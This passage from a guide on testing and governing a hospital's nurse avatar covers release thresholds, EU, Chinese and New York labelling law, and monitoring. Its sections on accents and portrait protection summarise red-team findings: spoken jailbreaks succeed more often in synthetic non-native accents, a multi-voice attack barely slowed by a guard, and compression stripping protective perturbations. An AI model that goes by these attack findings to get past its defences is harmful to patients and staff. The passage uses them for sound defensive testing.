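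The guard also adds delay because, unlike the prompt, it runs as a separate step. It took 136 milliseconds on a fast graphics card, and the delay budget described earlier left only 207 milliseconds for the avatar's face.

### Whether accent and language matter

Some models are easier to attack in certain accents. Feng and colleagues review work by Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025), who found that hostile requests succeeded more often in synthetic non-native accents than in native ones. Other researchers found that the SALMONN models became notably less robust under certain accents.

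The attack with 20 voices supports the same conclusion, since the guard hardly reduced its success. But it varied language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speed together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Its ten languages included Spanish but not Arabic. *Aegis* compared male and female attackers' voices and found differences of mostly a point or two, which could easily be due to chance.

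There is even less evidence on wrongful refusals. Feng and colleagues measured them with only one synthetic voice, a middle-aged man speaking English with a neutral accent. With the defensive prompt, a model might refuse an Arabic speaker's harmless questions more often or less often than his. Attacks may succeed most often in one group's language while another group gets the most wrongful refusals, so a fair test has to report both rates for each group.

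The hospital could ask staff and volunteers with different accents to record the same harmless and hostile questions, and have bilingual clinicians translate the questions into Spanish and Arabic. A hundred harmless questions per group would give only a rough answer, because reliably telling a 10% refusal rate from a 15% one takes roughly 700. Fewer may be enough if every group asks the same questions and the tester compares the results question by question.

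If the avatar does refuse one group of patients more often, it can call an interpreter or ask the patient to repeat an unclear question instead of refusing. This is an alternative to loosening the defence for everybody.

### Portraits that resist animation

The nurse's photograph may be on the hospital's website, where anyone can copy it. A protective change is a faint pattern added to a photograph to spoil what an animation model makes of it:

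protected picture = original picture + δ, with every value in δ between −ε and ε

On the usual colour scale from 0 to 255, a limit of ε = 8 would allow a value of 120 to become anything from 112 to 128. A program adjusts the pattern step by step within that limit to disrupt the model as much as possible.

Methods differ in what they try to disrupt. *Silence is Golden* (Gan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents Silencer, which is meant to keep the mouth shut. A talking-head model normally learns to match video frames of a person speaking the audio. Silencer searches for a pattern to add to the portrait that steers the model towards the original still image, whatever the audio contains. On one set of portraits, it cut the lip-sync score from 6.40 without protection to 4.06. Seven other protections scored between 5.6 and 6.7, so they mostly degraded the image while the mouth kept following the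 speech.

In *PhaseBreak*, Zhang, Li and Zhang (2026) aim to make the movement itself unusable. While generating a clip, a video model holds an internal description of each moment. Their program swaps some neighbouring descriptions, for example turning 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 into 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, and searches for a pattern that pushes the model towards the shuffled order. On the two generators they tested, protected pictures produced less regular movement. However, the owner needs full access to the generator that the attacker is likely to use, including its parameters, which a hospital can't get for most commercial services.

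Ordinary handling of a picture can undo this kind of protection. In *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026) protected 100 portraits, then compressed them as JPEG files and halved their size, much as a website or messaging app might. They then animated the portraits with Hallo, a talking-head model, and scored the lip-sync, with a higher score indicating weaker protection.

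| Protection | Lip-sync score when fresh | After compression and resizing |
|---|---|---|
| Silencer, first stage | 4.13 | 6.76 |
| PhotoGuard | 6.04 | 6.80 |
| Mist | 6.05 | 6.84 |
| AdvDM(−) | 6.77 | 6.89 |

Afterwards, all four scored above the 6.40 that Gan and colleagues measured for unprotected portraits in a similar test. The videos still had some visual damage, but the faces talked. Sun and colleagues didn't test Silencer's second stage, which its developers designed to resist deliberate cleaning, so that version may withstand it better.

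Protections against image editing gave more mixed results. Each was scored by how closely an edit of the protected picture resembles the same edit of the unprotected one, where 1 means identical and lower scores mean stronger protection. DF-RAP's developers built it to survive compression by social networks, but its score rose from 0.51 to 0.88 after compression and resizing, so it lost most of its protection. FaceLock kept much more of its effect, and its score rose only from 0.52 to 0.60. FaceShield, which according to *SRAP* (2026) uses blurring and filtering to withstand JPEG compression, went from 0.87 to 0.88, but by this measure it had little effect even before compression and resizing.

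Before relying on a protective change to the nurse's portrait, the hospital should upload the protected version to its own website, then download it and take a screenshot. It should try to animate both copies with several generators, including at least one that the protection's developer didn't use. Colleagues who know her can judge whether the results would fool them. Even if the protection passes, it covers only that photograph. Anyone who films the tablet can still get clear, unprotected pictures of her face, so nobody should tell her that her likeness is safe.

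### Deceiving somebody else's identity check

A convincing copy of the nurse could also phone the hospital's pharmacy or appear on a video call with the payroll office, as the fraudsters did in the Hong Kong case mentioned earlier. The *Aegis* experiments don't measure how often this works, because the bank agent checked callers by asking for a phone number and a security answer, not by recognising a face or voice. The results suggest that a security question is a weak substitute for that recognition, at least when the agent can read the answer in its records.

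The hospital's departments should stop treating a familiar face or voice as proof of identity. When a request involves anything valuable, they can call the nurse back on the number in the staff directory. With her permission, the security team could use her avatar to request a new password for a dummy account and count how many colleagues call her back. Before agreeing to the avatar, the nurse should also know that a good copy of her voice might pass her bank's voice recognition, so she can ask the bank for a different check.

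## Deciding whether to release, and watching the avatar in use

The hospital now has separate results on drug advice, skin colour, accents, expressions, refusals and hostile visitors, and somebody has to use them to decide whether to release the avatar. The sheet below is one proposed way to do this, and its thresholds are starting points for discussion. The hospital should settle the thresholds before anyone knows the results, because a team that has worked on an avatar for a year will be tempted to accept whatever it scored.

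| Aim | Measure | Threshold | Tested with | Limit or tradeable | Who may waive it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The nurse's terms cover the face, voice, scripts and languages in use | All covered, none expired | The nurse | Limit | Nobody, though she may change her terms |
| Safety | Dangerous advice, or a missing warning sign | None in 300 conversations per language | Staff playing patients in English, Spanish and Arabic | Limit | Nobody |
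| Fairness in appearance | ΔE between her portrait and the video | Median of 2 or less | The nurse, on the ward's tablets | Tradeable | The nurse |
| Fairness across languages | Patients who can repeat every warning sign in their own words | 90% in each language | 100 patients per language | Limit | Nobody |
| Personal fit | Medical advice given to 20 patient profiles that shouldn't affect it | No change of substance | Invented patients, in each language | Limit | Nobody |
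| Personal fit | Patients' rating of length and tone | 4 out of 5 | Patients in each language | Tradeable | Chief nurse |
| Emotion | Viewers who see concern, or annoyance, when it gives a warning | At least 70% concern, at most 5% annoyance | 60 viewers per language | Tradeable | Patients' panel |
| Robustness | Hostile conversations that extract another patient's details | None in 300 | Staff and hired testers | Limit | Nobody |
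| Robustness | Ordinary questions that it refuses | At most 5% in each accent group | Volunteers, by accent | Tradeable | Chief nurse and patients' panel |

The hospital doesn't release an avatar that misses any limit, however good its other results are. It trades one measure off against another only when comparing versions that meet every limit. For example, a looser defensive prompt might cut refusals from 6% to 4% but make the avatar's tone a little less welcome, and the chief nurse could reasonably accept that.

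The person who waives a threshold should be someone who bears the consequences, which rules out the vendor and the project manager. The nurse may accept a slightly wrong skin colour because the face is hers. Each waiver should be in writing and have an end date.

Suppose the avatar passes every row in English and Spanish, but only 81% of Arabic speakers can repeat the warning signs. The hospital could release the avatar in two languages and send interpreters to everyone else. That is fair if the interpreter comes promptly, but much less fair if Arabic-speaking patients wait four hours to go home.

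The hospital should test its present discharge talks in the same way, because human nurses make mistakes too, and strict limits can keep a useful avatar off the ward while patients leave with a hurried talk and a leaflet. If only 70% of patients can now repeat every warning sign, requiring 90% with the avatar is probably too strict. This leniency should not extend to dangerous advice, because a nurse's mistake affects one patient and a colleague may catch it, while a fault in the avatar can recur with every patient who asks the same question.

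### How many trials a claim needs

If an avatar fails with probability p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. So 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is no more than about 1%, but only for the mixture of people in the test. If the trials are split evenly among six groups, each group gets 50 trials and a bound of about 6%. An avatar that failed in 5% of conversations with one group would still have about an 8% chance of passing all 50 of that group's trials. To be 95% sure of all six groups at once, the hospital would have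 to accept a bound of about 9% for each.

This is why the sheet specifies 300 conversations in each language. At five minutes each, the 900 recordings last 75 hours, which is a lot of work but feasible for a hospital.

Even a 1% bound would allow one dangerous conversation a week on a ward that sends home 100 patients a week. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean trials per language, which is realistic only for text, where software can compare each dose with the approved instructions. The hospital therefore has to rely on the limits outside the model as well as on testing.

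The trials must also be independent. If staff write 30 conversations and run each ten times, they have 300 recordings, but in the worst case these count as only 30 trials, and the bound is 9.5%.

Good systems often fail a zero-failure rule. An avatar that fails once in 1,000 conversations has only a 41% chance of passing in all three languages. When an avatar fails, staff should find and fix the cause and write new test conversations, because repeating the old ones until it passes proves nothing. They could also plan from the start to run 475 trials and allow at most one failure, which gives the same 1% bound. If the fault could kill someone, they should still investigate that one failure.

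### Testing the whole avatar

Some faults, such as a smile during a warning, appear only when the avatar's parts run together, so in the 900 conversations someone should talk to the actual tablet on a noisy ward and sometimes interrupt it. Raters who did not help build the avatar should then watch the recordings.

Published standards mostly assess digital humans part by part. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, published *Framework and metrics for digital human application systems* (2022) as standard F.748.15. It has measures for image, speech, animation, interactive processing, and handling several kinds of input and output. According to the ITU, four Chinese companies, Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and Huawei, supported the work. A related standard, *Requirements and evaluation methods of non-interactive 2D real-person digital human application systems* (2022), covers recorded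 presenters and includes the accuracy and rhythm of the speech and the fit and comfort of the movement.

The agency has since turned to newer systems. Its *Framework and general technical requirements of foundation model enhanced digital human systems* (2025) lists safety and reliability among its goals, and CADE's *ITU publishes framework for customising digital humans* reports that a standard on customisation followed in April 2026. A hospital can use such documents to reject a vendor whose avatar has a poor voice or animation, but it still needs to test the avatar with its own patients and medicines.

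Academic benchmarks come closer to testing a conversation. *EvolvingAvatar* (2026) introduces InterHead-Bench, which scores interactive 3D heads on the accuracy of their movement, their conversational behaviour and how good they look to people. To judge looks, viewers choose between two clips without knowing which system made them. *THEval. Evaluation Framework for Talking Head Video Generation* uses eight measures of the head, mouth, eyebrows and face quality, and finds that many models synchronise lips well but struggle with expressiveness and clean detail. If a vendor advertises only its lip-sync score, its rivals probably do well on that measure too.

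The usual test sets are small. *StreamAvatar* (2025) tested its talking avatars on 50 clips of five seconds and 25 of twenty, about twelve and a half minutes in all, and sampled another 50 videos for interaction. *ECHO* (2026), which tries to make an avatar's emotion suit the conversation, also used 50 clips for its talking-face test. Samples of this size can be enough to rank two systems on picture quality. But if none of 50 clips contained a grossly unsuitable expression, the true rate of such clips could still be almost 6%.

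People's votes add less evidence about an avatar than they may seem to. The viewers recruited by Ki and colleagues made over 2,500 judgements, but they judged only 12 situations. Recruiting more viewers would not have shown how the avatar behaves in other situations.

### Duties to tell people in Europe

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act divides disclosure duties between the provider, usually the vendor, and the deployer. The dates below reflect the July 2026 changes described in William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) and Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026).

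| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Putting a machine-readable mark in generated sound, pictures, video and text | Provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before August |
| Telling people that software is inferring their emotions from biometric data, or sorting them into categories by it | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
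| Labelling deepfakes | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

Anyone may complain to the authorities. Fines go up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, the lower of the two applies. A hospital that retrains a vendor's system and runs it under its own name also becomes a provider.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these duties, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret them authoritatively. Providers don't have to tell people they are interacting with AI when that is obvious, but the Commission limits this exception to cases where there is almost no doubt and does not extend it to realistic avatars in virtual reality.

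The nurse avatar is probably also a deepfake under the law, even though the nurse agreed to it. The European Commission's examples of deepfakes include a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating the staff. Giving the avatar an invented face wouldn't change this, since the Commission also counts people who could plausibly exist.

The Commission recommends combining written, spoken and visual notices. A coloured frame can support a written label, so the artificial border suggested earlier for the nurse's face would work here too. Playing a tone, calling the avatar an "assistant" or including a sentence in the terms of use isn't enough on its own. One clear notice at the start is usually enough, but the Commission thinks reminders are probably necessary for health advice, for vulnerable users and where people may become attached to the avatar. The avatar must also answer truthfully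 when someone asks what it is.

On the ward, the avatar could open by saying, in the patient's language, "I'm a computer-made copy of one of our nurses, and she isn't on this call." A label should stay on the screen for patients who didn't hear this introduction. American hospitals have no duty under Article 50, but most of this advice costs little to follow.

### Watermarks and signed records

A visible label helps the patient at the bedside, and a machine-readable mark helps anyone who later finds a copied clip. There are two main kinds of these marks.

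A watermark is a set of small changes to the pixels or sound that a detector can find but people don't notice. The changes are part of the clip itself, so they may survive copying, though heavy editing can weaken them.

A signed provenance record is a note attached to the video file. The software computes a hash, a short number that depends on every part of the file, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone alters the video, its hash no longer matches the signed one. But a screen recording of the video doesn't include the record.

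The European Union's voluntary code, which the European Commission published on 10 June 2026, asks providers for both an invisible watermark and signed, time-stamped metadata, among other measures, according to the law firm Philip Lee. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, reads the metadata requirement as pointing to C2PA, an existing open standard for such records. The code also includes a common set of "AI" labels for deployers, according to Tech Policy Press. *EU AI Act Now Requires Visible Labels on Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content*, published by Dignited, reports that labels with words worked better than icons alone in user tests. Following the code is one accepted way to show compliance, and companies that don't follow it have to show that their own methods are adequate.

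The European Commission may exempt a live avatar's output from marking if people see it immediately, nobody records it, marking it isn't technically feasible, and viewers know it is AI-generated. A vendor would struggle to argue that marking isn't feasible now that Google watermarks its live avatars. The hospital would lose the exemption anyway as soon as it recorded conversations for quality checks.

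Neither kind of mark proves that a clip is trustworthy. If a fraudster copies the nurse avatar with the same vendor's software, the copy may carry the same watermark as the original. A record signed by the hospital could distinguish them, but few people will check it. Telling patients that the avatar appears only on bedside tablets would help more, because they would then know to be suspicious if they saw it anywhere else.

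### China and New York

China's labelling measures have applied since 1 September 2025. They require a label that people can see or hear, and a hidden one in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn viewers, and people who post generated material must declare it. A provider may supply a file without the visible or audible label if the customer asks for this and accepts the duty to add one. The provider must then keep a log for at least six months. The draft on digital humans described earlier would add a separate duty to disclose.

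New York's law is much narrower. Since 9 June 2026 it has required a conspicuous disclosure in advertisements that use a "synthetic performer". Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) stresses that the duty applies whenever such a performer appears, whether or not the advertisement misleads anyone. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. According to Hunton's *New York Enacts Law Regulating the Use of AI Generated “Synthetic Performers” in Advertising*, the law doesn't specify how the disclosure must be worded. It exempts audio-only advertisements and those that use AI only to translate a human performer's words.

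The definition in New York's advertising law, as given in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026), excludes anyone recognisable as a real person. An advertisement would therefore need a label under this law if it used an invented nurse, but not if it used the real nurse's avatar. Other New York rules protect real people's likenesses, but viewers may be just as mistaken about what they are watching when the avatar depicts a real person. At the bedside, neither avatar needs a label under this law, because discharge instructions aren't advertising.

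### Whether labels change what people believe or do

The experiments suggest that labels do something, though not always what lawmakers hoped.

Altay and Gilardi (2024) had nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain rate news headlines. When a headline carried an AI label, people rated it as less accurate and were less willing to share it, even if it was true or a human had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Much of the distrust arose because people assumed AI had done all the work.

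However, labels did not make messages less persuasive in a study by Gallegos and colleagues (2025), which showed about 1,600 Americans public policy messages written by a language model. Almost everyone who received an authorship label believed it, but people changed their minds as much when they thought AI had written the message as when they thought a human expert had.

Video may be even harder to discount. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing and warned them that it was fake. When they judged the person's guilt, the confession still influenced many of them, including some who believed the warning.

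Disclosing that a speaker is an AI can sharply change listeners' behaviour when they have a choice to make. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) tested voice chatbots on sales calls to more than 6,200 customers and found that announcing the chatbot at the start cut purchases by almost 80%. In an experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones did, but people felt less heard once they learned that AI had written the replies.

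None of these experiments used a talking avatar at a bedside, and the sales calls are old. Still, they suggest that a label probably won't protect patients from a persuasive mistake, so it can't make up for a failure in the safety row. A label may also lead some patients to ignore sound advice. Patients still have a right to know what the avatar is, so the hospital shouldn't hide it. Instead, it can compare two honest notices, one plain and one adding that clinicians have approved the medical text. It would assign them at random and count how many patients in each group can repeat the warning signs or ask for a human.

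### Complaints, updates and withdrawn consent

Release tests use the questions that staff thought of, and patients will ask others. In *The Watermarking Era*, Uuk (2026) reports a similar point from the EU's AI Office, that information on how people use a general-purpose model complements pre-release evaluations.

Complaints should be measured as a share of conversations. Suppose that in one month 1,000 English conversations lead to four complaints and 150 Arabic ones lead to three. The rates are 0.4% and 2%. If the true Arabic rate were also 0.4%, three or more complaints would arrive in only about 2% of months. Staff should watch the Arabic recordings now, but should not yet conclude that the avatar treats Arabic speakers worse.

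Receiving no complaints may be a worse sign if the complaint form exists only in English. A bilingual staff member should phone a random sample of patients in each language a few days after discharge. The hospital already knows which language each patient chose, but it has to ask about ethnicity. The ninth recital of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that deployers may exceptionally process sensitive data to detect bias, where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

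Vendors change their models, sometimes without much notice. The contract should let the hospital stay on a fixed version until it has tested the next one. Staff can keep a set of 200 questions and compare the two versions' answers one by one. Suppose the new version gets 12 questions wrong that the old one got right, and three right that the old one got wrong. If the update had made no real difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so the hospital should refuse the update for now. A single new answer that could kill somebody is also reason enough to refuse it. The questions test only what the avatar says, so raters also need to compare a few dozen recordings for changes in voice and expression.

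Consent can also lapse or be withdrawn, so the tablet should check the nurse's permission before each conversation. A withdrawal then takes effect without anyone having to remember which wards use her avatar.

### Monitoring feelings without watching faces

Patients are unlikely to become dependent on a discharge avatar after ten minutes with it, but it is worth counting those who ask to talk to it again without a medical question, ask whether it will miss them, or refuse to speak to staff instead. Operators of a companion app should look for longer sessions late at night, users who repeatedly say goodbye but keep talking, and users who say they have cancelled plans.

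A company could go further and estimate each user's mood from the face and voice, and there is a real case for doing so. A nurse at the bedside would notice a patient crying, and an avatar that ignores the tears seems callous. If someone is alone at home, nobody else may notice.

When few patients are in serious distress, though, most alarms can be false. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients are in serious distress, and software detects 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. It raises 107 alarms, of which eight are real. The hospital has analysed 1,000 faces to find eight people in distress, and has missed two others. Patients who know that the tablet is analysing their mood may also stop confiding in it, and the participants in *PRISM-X* objected most to this sort of inference.

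The European Commission notes that the EU AI Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk wherever it doesn't forbid it, and that telling people about it doesn't make it lawful. The Act's definition covers only inferences from biometric data, so searching a transcript for "I want to die" appears to fall outside it, though health privacy rules still apply.

The hospital should not monitor patients' faces. It can search transcripts for a short list of urgent phrases, tell patients that it does so, and delete the text after a fixed period unless a complaint is open. It can count usage without recording names. Because staff are nearby, they can also ask each patient how she is. A companion service has no ward staff, so it has more reason to watch for danger, but it also holds far more intimate conversations. It could show users how many hours they spend on the service and let them decide whether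 anyone else may see that figure, while still checking automatically for signs of immediate danger.

### When to switch it off

The hospital should write its conditions down before release, when nobody is under pressure to keep the service running.

| What has happened | What goes off | When it may return |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse withdraws, or her terms expire | Her avatar, everywhere, at once | If she signs again |
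| Dangerous advice reaches a patient | That language, or all three if they may share the cause | After a repair and fresh trials |
| The avatar reveals another patient's details | Every tablet | After staff have found and closed the route |
| The vendor changes a model without warning | Every tablet, unless the old version can be restored | After the comparison of answers |
| One language group falls below 90% on the warning signs | The avatar for that group, with interpreters instead | When a new sample reaches 90% |

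Any nurse on the ward should be able to turn off a tablet without asking permission. Turning off all the tablets needs a named clinician who is on call day and night. The hospital should practise turning them all off, without announcing it beforehand, and time how long it takes until the last one is off.

Patients will still be going home that day, so each ward needs printed instructions in all three languages and enough staff to explain them. An avatar of an invented nurse can replace the real nurse's avatar if that nurse withdraws, but both use the same language model, so if the fault is in the model, the replacement would give the same bad advice.
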